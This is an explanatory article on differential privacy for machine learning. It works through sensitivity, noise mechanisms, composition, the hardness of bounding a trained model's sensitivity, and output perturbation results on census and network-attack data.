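# Why the sensitivity of trained models is hard to bound, and what this means for differentially private machine learning

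## What does differential privacy promise about a trained model, and what is sensitivity?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for limiting what published results reveal about any one person in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. An algorithm meets the standard by adding enough random noise that its output would look much the same with or without any one person's record. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and Google, Apple and Microsoft have used it to collect statistics on how people use their software.

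Machine-learning researchers apply the same standard to trained models. A model's parameters are also calculated from data, sometimes very personal data, and can leak it. Large language models, for example, have reproduced passages of their training text word for word. How much noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one person's record could change it. Sensitivity takes one line to work out for a count or an average, but it is usually too hard to work out for a trained model, and much of the research on private machine learning is about ways to cope with that.

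Simpler protections fail in well-known ways. Dwork and Roth (2014), in the standard textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how matching "anonymised" medical records against the public voter roll identified the records of the governor of Massachusetts. Publishing only totals can also reveal private information. Someone who knows that Mr X is in a medical database can find out whether he has the sickle cell trait by getting the number of people in it with the trait and subtracting the number with the trait who are not named X.

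### The definition

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. Let M be a randomised algorithm, for instance a whole training procedure whose outcome is a list of learned parameters. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

So changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small slack δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. If some harm had a 1% chance of happening to you without your record in the data, then at ε = 1 it has at most a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ.

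A survey method from the 1960s satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Each person flips a coin and, on tails, answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully. On heads, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. People whose true answer is yes say yes with probability 3/4, and everyone else says yes with probability 1/4, so the ratio is 3 and ε is ln 3, about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate how common a true yes is, because the probability of a random answer is known.

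Suppose an attacker has a trained model and wants to know whether Alice's record was in the training data. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) restates the definition of differential privacy to say that the chance of detecting Alice's record when it is there is at most e^ε times the chance of a false alarm when it is not, plus δ. An attacker who accepts false alarms 1% of the time can therefore detect her record at most about 7.4% of the time at ε = 2. At ε = 10 the limit is above 100%, so it rules out nothing at that false-alarm rate. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, analysts typically choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics, while the usual ceiling in deep learning is 10.

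The slack δ should also be small, because an algorithm that published each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the definition. With n people in the data, it would expose δn of them on average, so the common advice is to set δ far below 1/n. With Gaussian noise, which most private training uses, the privacy loss can also exceed ε, but usually only by a little rather than by exposing a full record.

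Comparisons of ε values depend on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some analysts let them differ by adding or removing a record, others by replacing one record with another. For a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing a record changes the result by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. A guarantee for replacement is therefore roughly twice as strong as one for removal at the same ε.

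### What the promise covers in a released model

Differential privacy limits the effect of taking part in a study, but not what the study can reveal about people like you. In Dwork and Roth's example, researchers learn from a medical database that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. His premiums would have risen even if he had stayed out of the study, so this is not a privacy breach under the definition. Similarly, a model trained with differential privacy on hospital records can become very good at guessing a stranger's diagnosis from their age and prescriptions.

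The promise also depends on what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained privately from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The guarantee is weaker for a person whose writing fills many sequences, and for a passage that occurs more than once, because the accounting treats each copy as a separate record. Google's data mixture could include a document up to seven times. For a group of k records, ε becomes kε, so the formal bound for a passage in seven sequences is ε = 14, a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. This is the worst case the theorem allows, and the real leak may be far smaller.

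The data mixture for that model holds 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, which puts δ near 1/n. The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, but because the noise is Gaussian, this value is less alarming than that advice would suggest.

Google's team then tried to extract training text. They prompted the model with 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50 tokens. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. Unlike this test of one kind of attack, the differential privacy proof applies to all attacks, though the protection it guarantees depends on the value of ε and on what counts as one record.

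A differential privacy guarantee covers only the data that went through the private algorithm. If a company trains a model normally on web text and then fine-tunes it privately on customer emails, the guarantee protects the emails but not the web text. It also doesn't cover the raw data, which the company's staff hold and must keep safe by other means. An (ε, δ) guarantee with ε above zero doesn't justify claiming that re-identification is impossible. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor whose customers are told that it will be. Such claims were one reason for the agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

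### Sensitivity and the two noise recipes

Let f be the calculation whose result someone wants to release. Its sensitivity is the largest change between any two neighbouring datasets:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₂, over all neighbouring D and D′.

The double bars with the subscript 2 mean the L2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance. The maximum is over every possible pair of datasets, including unrealistic ones, regardless of the dataset actually held. People therefore also call Δ the global sensitivity, to distinguish it from local sensitivity, which considers only pairs that include that dataset.

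The Laplace mechanism is the older of the two standard methods. It measures sensitivity in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate. It then adds noise to each coordinate from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ₁/ε, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. The result satisfies the definition with δ = 0. Dwork and Roth use the mechanism to count how many people in the 2010 US census, which covered a country of 300 million, had each of 10,000 first names. Each person has one first name and so changes one count by 1, which makes Δ₁ = 1. At ε = 1, there is a 95% probability that none of the 10,000 counts is off by more than about 12.

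The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to each coordinate, with

standard deviation = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is now the L2 sensitivity. It needs δ above zero. In exchange it copes much better with long lists of numbers. If one record shifts each of a million parameters by the same small amount a, the L1 change is 1,000,000a, but the L2 change is only 1,000a. Models have many parameters, so private training nearly always uses Gaussian noise.

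Dwork and Roth state this formula for ε between 0 and 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that it is far from tight when ε is small and cannot be extended to large ε. Their exact calibration, computed numerically, cuts the noise variance by at least a third. The classical formula is still used because it can be calculated by hand.

Suppose we average 10,000 people's values, each between 0 and 1. Replacing one person's value changes the total by at most 1 and the average by at most 1/10,000, so Δ = 0.0001. With δ = 10^-5 and ε = 1, which is the edge of the range that the formula's proof covers, the square root is 4.84 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. If the people are a random sample and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average already has a standard error of about 0.003 from sampling, six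 times as much. With only 100 people, the noise grows to 0.05 and exceeds the sampling error of 0.03. Differential privacy suits large datasets because privacy noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

Δ is finite in the example because each value has a minimum and a maximum. If incomes had no upper limit, one very rich person could change the average by any amount, so Δ would be infinite and no finite amount of noise would be enough. The usual remedy is to cap every value at some limit before averaging. A low limit biases the average, but raising it requires more noise.

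### Three rules for combining private steps

The guarantee of a differentially private algorithm is preserved under post-processing, which means that no further computation on the output can weaken it unless that computation uses the original data again. People who download a trained model can therefore probe its parameters, compress them or combine them with any other information they have, and the original (ε, δ) still holds. The same property applies during training, so if the gradients are private, the parameters computed from them are private too.

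The privacy losses from several releases of the same data add up, and the rules for adding them are called composition. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who sees a running count of staff in cancer treatment. Each count alone is harmless, but if the count goes up on the day you took off for a medical appointment, your employer could infer that you are the new patient. In the simplest rule, the ε values and the δ values just add, so k releases at ε each have a total of kε. Designers therefore divide a total privacy budget among the steps. A sharper rule, advanced composition, makes the total grow roughly with √k when each ε is small, in exchange for a slightly larger δ. In Dwork and Roth's example, a man's data sits in 10,000 private databases over his lifetime, and his total loss must stay within ε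 = 1. Simple addition allows each database an ε of 1/10,000, while advanced composition allows about 1/801. Training a model is also a composition, because each step uses the data, and VaultGemma took 100,000 steps.

Random subsampling gives some of that back. If a private algorithm runs on a random fraction q of the records, any given person's record is usually left out of the batch, and then the output cannot depend on it. When each record enters the batch independently with probability q, a guarantee of ε on the batch becomes ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) for the whole dataset, which is close to qε when ε is small. With q = 1% and ε = 1, it is 0.017. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) gives a general method that covers several ways of drawing the batch, which earlier work had analysed one at a time. The draw must be random and stay secret, because Alice's guarantee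 is only ε against an attacker who knows she was in the batch.

### What training computes

Most training has the same form, which Sarwate, in *Machine Learning with Differential Privacy*, sets out under the name empirical risk minimisation. The data are n pairs of an input x_i and a label y_i. A loss function ℓ(w; x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters w predicts y from x. Training looks for the w that makes the average loss smallest, often with a penalty on large parameters, the regularisation term:

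F(w; D) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; x_i, y_i) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Gradient descent minimises the cost function F in steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇F, the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and moves the parameters w a short way in the opposite direction: w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇F(w_t), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient at each step from a small random subsample of the records, called a batch.

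How much one record can change the outcome depends heavily on the shape of the loss. Four properties matter, and each must hold for all parameter values w and w′.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| L-Lipschitz | The loss changes by at most L times the change in the parameters, so no gradient is longer than L | ℓ(w) − ℓ(w′) ≤ L‖w − w′‖ |
| β-smooth | The gradient itself changes gradually, with no kinks | ‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖ |
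| Convex | The curve never dips below its tangents, so any low point is a global minimum | ℓ(w′) ≥ ℓ(w) + ∇ℓ(w)·(w′ − w) |
| λ-strongly convex | The curve rises above its tangents at least as fast as a fixed parabola, so there is one minimum and a small tilt moves it little | ℓ(w′) ≥ ℓ(w) + ∇ℓ(w)·(w′ − w) + (λ/2)‖w′ − w‖² |

Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, has the loss ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)) when the labels y are ±1. If no input is longer than 1, this loss is 1-Lipschitz, ¼-smooth and convex. It is not strongly convex, because the curve flattens out far from the origin, but adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² makes it λ-strongly convex. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and in general nobody knows a useful Lipschitz constant L or smoothness constant β for it.

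### The missing number

To release a trained model with the Gaussian mechanism, one would take f to be the entire training run and Δ to be the greatest distance between the parameters learned from any two neighbouring datasets. In the average, each record enters once, with a weight of 1/n. In training, a record changes the first gradient, which changes the parameters at which the second step computes every other record's gradient, and the effect continues through the later steps. Even for a single gradient of a neural network, Ponomareva and colleagues note that the sensitivity can be infinite, or finite but "difficult to compute or bound". DP-SGD, the method behind VaultGemma, therefore limits the size of each record's gradient. Without some such step, the formula can't give the amount of noise to add, because it needs a value for Δ, and the parameters from one training run don't show how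 far one different record would have moved them.

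## Why can the sensitivity of a trained model not simply be calculated?

The sensitivity can be calculated for a few kinds of learner. A naive Bayes classifier, an old method of sorting emails into spam and not spam, needs only counts of how many emails of each kind there are and how many of each kind contain each word on a list. If the list has 100 words, adding one email raises the count for its kind by 1 and at most 100 of the word counts by 1 each, so the L2 sensitivity of the whole set of counts is at most √101, or about 10. The designer adds noise to the counts and calculates the classifier from the noisy counts. The classifier is then private too, by the post-processing rule. A histogram is simpler, because adding a record raises one bar by 1.

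These cases are easy because each record adds its own term to a total, and that term has a known maximum size that doesn't depend on any other record. For example, a sum of values between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of 1 whatever the data. The calculation is harder when the terms depend on one another. In Σ|x_i − x̄|, the total distance of the values from their average x̄, changing one value moves the average, which affects every other term. The sensitivity is 2(n−1)/n, just under 2, but showing this takes a short proof. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use both functions in *DPrivBench*, a set of 713 questions that tests whether language models can check claims about differential privacy.

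In gradient descent, the terms depend on one another at every step, and there may be thousands of steps. Four obstacles make it hard to calculate a usable value for the sensitivity. Sensitivity is a maximum over all possible datasets, the best model has no formula and may not be unique, the true sensitivity may be large, and calculating it exactly may take an impractical amount of computing.

### The maximum covers every possible dataset

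Suppose a record consists of ten yes-or-no answers and a yes-or-no label. There are then 2,048 possible records and about 10^331 possible datasets of 100 records. Nobody can train a model on each of them and compare the results, and real records have far more than eleven entries.

A company could instead retrain on the data it holds, leaving out a different record each time, and measure how far the parameters move. With 50,000 records, that means 50,000 extra training runs. These runs would not cover changes that introduce a record the company doesn't have, or any other dataset. Researchers can certify how far one changed record could move a training run on a given dataset, but the bound holds only for that dataset. Noise scaled to this bound would not be safe, because the amount of noise would depend on the data and could help an attacker tell two neighbouring datasets apart.

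### The best model may have no formula, or may not be unique

The second obstacle is that the learned parameters usually have no explicit formula to which the definition of Δ could be applied. For logistic regression, setting the gradient to zero gives an equation that cannot be solved by algebra, so software finds the answer by repeated small corrections.

Even when a formula gives the trained parameters, the sensitivity can be infinite. In linear regression with one parameter, squared-error loss and no penalty term, the best parameter is w = Σx_i y_i / Σx_i². Suppose all inputs and labels lie between −1 and 1, and every input is 0 except Alice's, which is 0.001. If her label is 1, w is 1,000, and if her label is −1, w is −1,000. This gap grows without limit as her input approaches 0, so the sensitivity is infinite although every record is bounded. A penalty on large parameters would make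 the sensitivity finite by keeping the denominator away from zero.

A further problem with neural networks is that many different lists of parameters describe the same model. Most networks contain layers of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the network's answers. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, about 10^158. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out also leaves the answers unchanged.

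More than one set of parameters can minimise the cost, so the distance between two trained models depends on which of these sets the training procedure returns. Calculating the sensitivity would require analysing the procedure itself, including its starting point and the order in which it reads the data.

### The true sensitivity may be large

A model with a single parameter w shows that the trouble isn't always in the mathematics. Let every record be a number z, either +1 or −1, and let its loss be

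ℓ(w; z) = (w² − 1)² − c·z·w,

where c is a small positive constant. The first part has two equally low points, at w = −1 and w = +1, with a hump between them at 0. The second part tilts the curve slightly, to the right if z is +1 and to the left if z is −1. Averaged over n records, the cost is (w² − 1)² − c·z̄·w, where z̄ is the average of the z values. If z̄ is positive the lowest point is near +1, and if z̄ is negative it is near −1. With n odd, z̄ is never exactly zero, so there is always one best w. (With n even, a tie would leave two.)

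Now take 1,001 records and c = 0.1, and change one +1 into −1.

| Records of +1 and −1 | Best w | Best w after the change | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 101 | 1.00983 | 1.00981 | 0.00002 |
| 501 and 500 | 1.00001 | −1.00001 | 2.00002 |

Changing one record barely moves the best model when the majority is large, but when the majority is a single record, it can move the best model from one low point to the other. This jump is just over 2 for every odd n, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the sensitivity, whereas the sensitivity of an average falls as 1/n. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, the Gaussian mechanism would need noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7 to hide a jump of 2, and it would be almost impossible to tell from the released w which side had the majority.

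A cleverer proof could not lower this number, because the leak is real. An attacker who knows that the other 1,000 records split evenly can read Alice's record from the sign of w. If her record were one of the 900, changing it would flip the sign only if 399 other people had already changed theirs. The definition of sensitivity does not account for how unlikely an even split is.

The example also shows that a cost function can be much less sensitive than its minimiser. If w stays between −2 and 2, changing one of the 1,001 records changes the cost at any given w by at most 0.0004, but it can move the minimiser by 2, about 5,000 times as much. Noise scaled to the cost function's sensitivity would therefore be too small to hide Alice's record when added to the minimiser.

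One question in *DPrivBench* tests this distinction. It describes an algorithm that finds the minimiser of a function F and adds noise matched to the sensitivity of F. The question is whether the algorithm is differentially private, and the right answer is no. Gemini-3-Pro answered yes in all five trials. GPT-5.4-High was right in one trial of five, GPT-5.5-High in two, and Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5-High in three. Wang, Huang and colleagues adapted the question from a theorem that does guarantee privacy, because its noise is matched to the sensitivity of the minimiser. They suggest that the models filled in this missing assumption from their training data. GPT-5.5-High still got 88% of the benchmark's 125 research-level questions right, and GPT-5-High got more than 99% of the textbook ones.

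### Exact calculation is computationally hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose solutions are quick to check.

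The standard result for neural networks is by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. They take a ReLU network with fixed weights and ask whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range. This is NP-complete. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can calculate

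1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A last unit adds up the results. Its output equals the number of clauses only if some choice of inputs satisfies them all, so a fast answer to the question about output ranges would solve the puzzle.

This theorem is about a network that has already finished training. It doesn't cover datasets or neighbouring pairs, so it doesn't prove that the sensitivity of training is hard to compute. Still, it is reasonable to infer that it is. Both problems involve searching over all possible inputs to a long calculation full of ReLU units, and each training step includes computing the network's output, because the gradient depends on the network's error. It would be surprising if running thousands of these steps in a row made the search easier.

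Sensitivity can be NP-hard to compute even for calculations much simpler than training a model. Consider a set of counts such as "people aged 30 to 40 who earn between 20,000 and 30,000". One person affects every count whose range includes them, so the sensitivity depends on the greatest number of ranges that overlap at one point. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021) builds on an earlier proof that finding the L1 sensitivity of such a set is NP-hard. Local sensitivity, which considers only changes to the dataset at hand, can also be hard to compute. For counts that combine several database tables, *Computing Local Sensitivities of Counting Queries with Joins* (2020) includes a proof that it is NP-hard even to decide whether the local sensitivity is above zero. That hardness comes from long and complicated queries, and for any fixed query the running time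 grows only as a power of the size of the database.

A good approximation would usually be enough if it were easy to compute, because noise can safely be a little too large. Many of the results on approximation concern a related quantity, the Lipschitz constant of a network with respect to its input, which measures how fast the output can change as the input changes. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) showed that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for a two-layer ReLU network. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer that are convex in their input.

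For three-layer ReLU networks, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. This is because it is already NP-hard to tell whether a two-layer network ever gives a positive output. Adding one more ReLU unit at the end turns this into the question of whether the Lipschitz constant is zero, and any approximation within a fixed factor must be zero exactly when the constant is.

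*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) comes closest to addressing the sensitivity of a minimiser. It studies how fast the solution of an optimisation problem moves when the numbers that define the problem change. The objective is quadratic and strictly convex, and the solution must satisfy a list of linear constraints, so there is exactly one solution. As the inputs change, different constraints come into force, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The paper proves that the maximum rate of movement is NP-hard to approximate within any fixed factor below √(17/16), or about 1.03. Even when only one input number varies, the rate is NP-hard to approximate within some fixed factor. The exact rate is quick to compute if either the number of constraints or the number of variables is fixed.

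Their problem has a list of constraints, which ordinary regularised training does not, and its inputs change continuously, whereas neighbouring datasets differ by a whole record. But the result shows that having a single well-defined minimiser does not guarantee that we can calculate how far it moves when the inputs change.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, studied a standard upper estimate of the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network, for the case where every coordinate of the input may change by the same maximum amount. They found a fast algorithm that approximates this estimate to within a factor of Grothendieck's constant, which is less than 1.783. Computing the estimate is essentially a known matrix problem, and earlier researchers had shown that approximating that problem more closely is NP-hard if the Unique Games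 Conjecture, which is unproved, is true.

The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. An OpenAI model proved it in October 2026 (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026), and a computer has checked a version of the proof. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof gives a fast way to turn any 3-SAT formula into a Unique Games puzzle in which one can satisfy either nearly all of the rules or hardly any. The hardness result for matrices therefore no longer needs the conjecture as an assumption.

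Some papers on Lipschitz constants derive more exact limits on running time from another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI announced later in October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis, and published a computer-checkable proof. A disproof would force researchers to revisit some of those limits, but the NP-hardness results above don't use the hypothesis.

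NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so particular cases can be manageable. Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of 300-ReLU networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, even though their method can take exponential time.

### A bound that follows the run step by step

Differential privacy requires only an upper bound on the sensitivity, and there is a standard way to derive one without searching over datasets. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) developed it in *Train faster, generalize better* to explain why trained models do well on new data, rather than for privacy. They considered the same training procedure run on two neighbouring datasets and bounded how much further apart the two models can get at each step.

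Take plain gradient descent on n records, where D and D′ differ by the replacement of one record. Both runs start from the same parameters, and gap(t) is the distance between them after t steps. At the next step, their gradients can differ for two reasons. The runs are at different points, and if the loss is β-smooth, that accounts for a difference of at most β·gap(t). One record is also different. Its gradient has a weight of 1/n and a length of at most L in either run, which adds at most 2L/n. Multiplying by the step size η gives

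gap(t+1) ≤ (1 + ηβ)·gap(t) + 2ηL/n.

If the loss is convex and η is at most 2/β, a gradient step on the same data never moves two points further apart, so the factor 1 + ηβ becomes 1. If the loss is λ-strongly convex and η is at most 1/β, a step moves the points closer together and the factor becomes 1 − ηλ. The changed record adds the same small term, 2ηL/n, in all three cases, but how that term grows or shrinks over later steps depends on the shape of the loss.

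For example, if n = 50,000, L = 1, β = 10, η = 0.001 and training runs for 5,000 steps, with λ = 1 in the strongly convex case, each push is 4 × 10⁻⁸.

| Loss | Factor per step | Bound after T steps | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1 − ηλ | never above 2L/(nλ) | 0.00004 |
| Convex | 1 | 2ηLT/n | 0.0002 |
| Smooth, not convex | 1 + ηβ | (2L/(nβ))·((1 + ηβ)^T − 1) | about 10^16 |

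If the loss is convex, the bound on sensitivity is the sum of the changes that one example can cause at each step, and the Gaussian mechanism at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5 would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.001 to each parameter. Without convexity, the bound also grows by 1% at each step, and that growth compounds to a factor of about 4 × 10^21 over 5,000 steps.

No run in the example could produce a change of 10^16. With a gradient of length at most 1 and a step size of 0.001, each step moves the parameters by at most 0.001, so each run ends within 5 of its starting point and the two runs end at most 10 apart. This crude limit is lower than the recursion's after about 1,350 steps, but it is also useless for privacy. It doesn't shrink as n grows, and at ε = 1 it requires noise of about 48 on every parameter, when training can move the whole model by at most 5.

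Exponential growth can happen, though. In one example, gradient descent runs on the two-well loss from w = 0, the top of the hump, with 50,001 records, c = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01. The first dataset has a majority of one for +1, and the second has a majority of one for −1. After one step the runs are 0.00000004 apart. Near the hump each step then widens the gap by 4%, and within 450 steps one run is close to +1 and the other close to −1. If both runs start from w = 0.5 instead, both end near +1, less than a millionth apart. The recursion gives the same bound for both starting points, because it contains only L, β, η and n. Hardt and colleagues also note that full gradient descent on non-convex losses is not stable in general.

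Hardt, Recht and Singer also trained real networks twice with the same random seed, on datasets that differed in one randomly chosen record, and compared the parameters every 100 updates. They used three image datasets and one text dataset. The distance between the parameters grew less than proportionally to the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth, and they called their bounds pessimistic. The distance grew much faster when they put the changed record at the start of training. These tests show that a typical record in ordinary data has a modest effect, but they can't establish the sensitivity Δ, which must cover the most influential record in the worst possible dataset.

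Hardt and colleagues mainly analysed stochastic gradient descent, for which their bounds limit only the average gap over the random choice of records. Suppose that each of the 5,000 steps uses one record, drawn at random from the 50,000. In about nine runs out of ten the changed record never comes up, and the two models are identical. When it does come up, that step can push the models apart by as much as 2ηL = 0.002, with no division by n. For a convex loss the average gap is at most 0.0002, as in the table, but δ = 10^-5 is far too small to cover an event that happens in one run out of ten.

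For non-convex losses, the gap between models trained with and without a changed record can be bounded on average, because the changed record usually appears late in training. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, the gap then has little time to grow. This argument gives no useful bound on the worst case.

The recursion also needs L and β, which are unknown for a real neural network. In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, Wang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2019) write that methods for adding noise to the learned parameters or the cost function are very hard to extend to non-convex training because the sensitivity is difficult to compute. Most private algorithms for non-convex losses add noise to the gradients instead.

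## When can noise be added to the learned parameters?

Adding noise to the learned parameters requires a limit on how far one record can move them. Such a limit exists for models with a convex loss and a penalty on large parameters, such as regularised logistic regression. Output perturbation trains such a model as usual, adds one random vector to the learned parameters and releases the sum. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) proved the limit for linear classifiers, which predict yes or no from the sign of w·x, where x is the input and w the learned parameters. It also tested the method on real data.

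The sensitivity of the learned parameters is at most 2/(nλ) if every input vector has norm at most 1 and the loss is convex and never changes by more than the score does. Here n is the number of records and λ is the weight of the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖².

### Why one record can't move the minimum further

Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets that differ in one record, z in D and z′ in D′. Let w be the best parameters for D and w′ the best for D′. The proof bounds how steep the cost function for D′ can be at w.

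The cost function for D is at its lowest at w, so its gradient there is zero. The cost function for D′ differs from it in one term, which has a weight of 1/n, so

∇F(w; D′) = (1/n)·(∇ℓ(w; z′) − ∇ℓ(w; z)).

For a linear classifier, the gradient of one record's loss is the input x multiplied by the slope of the loss, which is between −1 and 1. If inputs have length at most 1, each of the two gradients also has length at most 1, so ∇F(w; D′) has length at most 2/n.

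A cost function that curves upwards everywhere can't be nearly flat far from its minimum. To make this exact, take the inequality that defines strong convexity, write it once for w and w′ and once with the two swapped, and add the results:

(∇F(w; D′) − ∇F(w′; D′))·(w − w′) ≥ λ‖w − w′‖².

The gradient at w′ is zero because w′ minimizes the objective for D′. A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so ‖∇F(w; D′)‖ ≥ λ‖w − w′‖. The left side is at most 2/n, so ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2/(nλ).

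The 2/n comes from the bounds on the inputs and on the slope of the loss, and the λ comes from the penalty. The loss must be convex because the downward curvature of a non-convex loss could cancel the upward curvature of the penalty. This cancellation is why one record could move the best w by 2 in the model with two low points.

The stability recursion gives the same limit for gradient descent on strongly convex losses. This proof is more general in one respect, since it holds for any method of finding the minimum.

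The noise vector b has a probability density proportional to exp(−(nλε/2)·‖b‖). All directions are equally likely, and longer vectors are less likely. Changing one record moves the centre of the distribution of the released parameters by at most 2/(nλ), so it changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. The release therefore satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy. With d parameters, the average length of the noise vector is 2d/(nλε).

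### The cost on census data

The Adult dataset comes from US census records, and the task is to predict from age, sex, education, occupation and similar facts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Chaudhuri and colleagues removed incomplete records, leaving 45,220, and turned each category into yes-or-no columns, giving 105 columns in total. They then scaled each column to a maximum of 1 and each record to a length of at most 1. Strictly, the column maximums should come from outside the data, because one person's record can determine a maximum. About 25% of the people earn more than $50,000, so always guessing "no" is wrong about 25% of the time.

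The table gives their errors for logistic regression at ε = 0.1, the average length of the noise vector, and the greatest length the trained model can have before noise is added. When all the parameters are zero, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on every record, so the penalty on the best model can't exceed ln 2, and its length is at most √(2 ln 2/λ).

| λ | Average noise length | Longest possible model | Error without noise | Error with noise |
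|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 464,000 | 3,700 | 15.3% | 53.2% |
| 10^-4 | 460 | 118 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 10^-3 | 46 | 37 | 17.6% | 43.1% |
| 10^-2 | 4.6 | 12 | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| 10^-1.5 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 24.8% | 24.6% |

With a weak penalty, the noise vector is many times longer than the learned parameter vector, and the predictions are about as accurate as coin tosses. The best private model has λ = 10^-2 and an error of 24.0%, about one percentage point better than always guessing "no". The best model without privacy has an error of 15.3%.

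Most of that 8.7-point gap comes from the penalty. At λ = 10^-2 the penalty alone raises the error to 23.2%, and the noise adds only 0.7 points. Privacy reduces accuracy here mainly because it requires a penalty so heavy that the model can hardly fit the data. Ten times as many records, or ε = 1 instead of 0.1, would allow λ = 10^-3 with the same noise length of 4.6, and the error without noise at that setting is 17.6%.

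These results look slightly better than they should, because Chaudhuri and colleagues chose λ by comparing errors on the data, and that choice can itself leak information. They also designed a private way to choose λ. It splits the data into parts, trains a private model with a different λ on each part but one, and counts each model's mistakes on the remaining part. It then picks a model at random, strongly favoring those with few mistakes. Each model gets only a fraction of the records, and the Adult dataset was too small for this.

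Output perturbation did better on KDDCup99, a dataset of network connections where the task is to recognise denial-of-service attacks. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a random 70,000 of its roughly 5 million records, with 119 columns. Always guessing "no attack" is wrong about 20% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the best logistic regression had an error of 3.0% with output perturbation and 0.16% without privacy. They also trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for records far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Its best errors were 0.9% with output perturbation and 0.13% without privacy. The private models therefore made about 19 and 7 times as many mistakes as the non-private ones. The noise vector was hardly shorter than on the census data, with a length of about 3.4 at λ = 10^-2. But attacks are much easier to tell apart from normal traffic than high earners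 are from low earners, so a heavily penalised model still works.

The length of the noise also grows in proportion to the number of parameters d, or to √d if the noise is Gaussian. On the census data at λ = 10^-2, Gaussian noise with δ = 10^-5 would have a length of about 2.2, compared with 4.6 for the noise with δ = 0. For a model with a million parameters at the same ε, the Gaussian noise would be about 200 times shorter than the noise with δ = 0.

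### Other losses and ordinary training software

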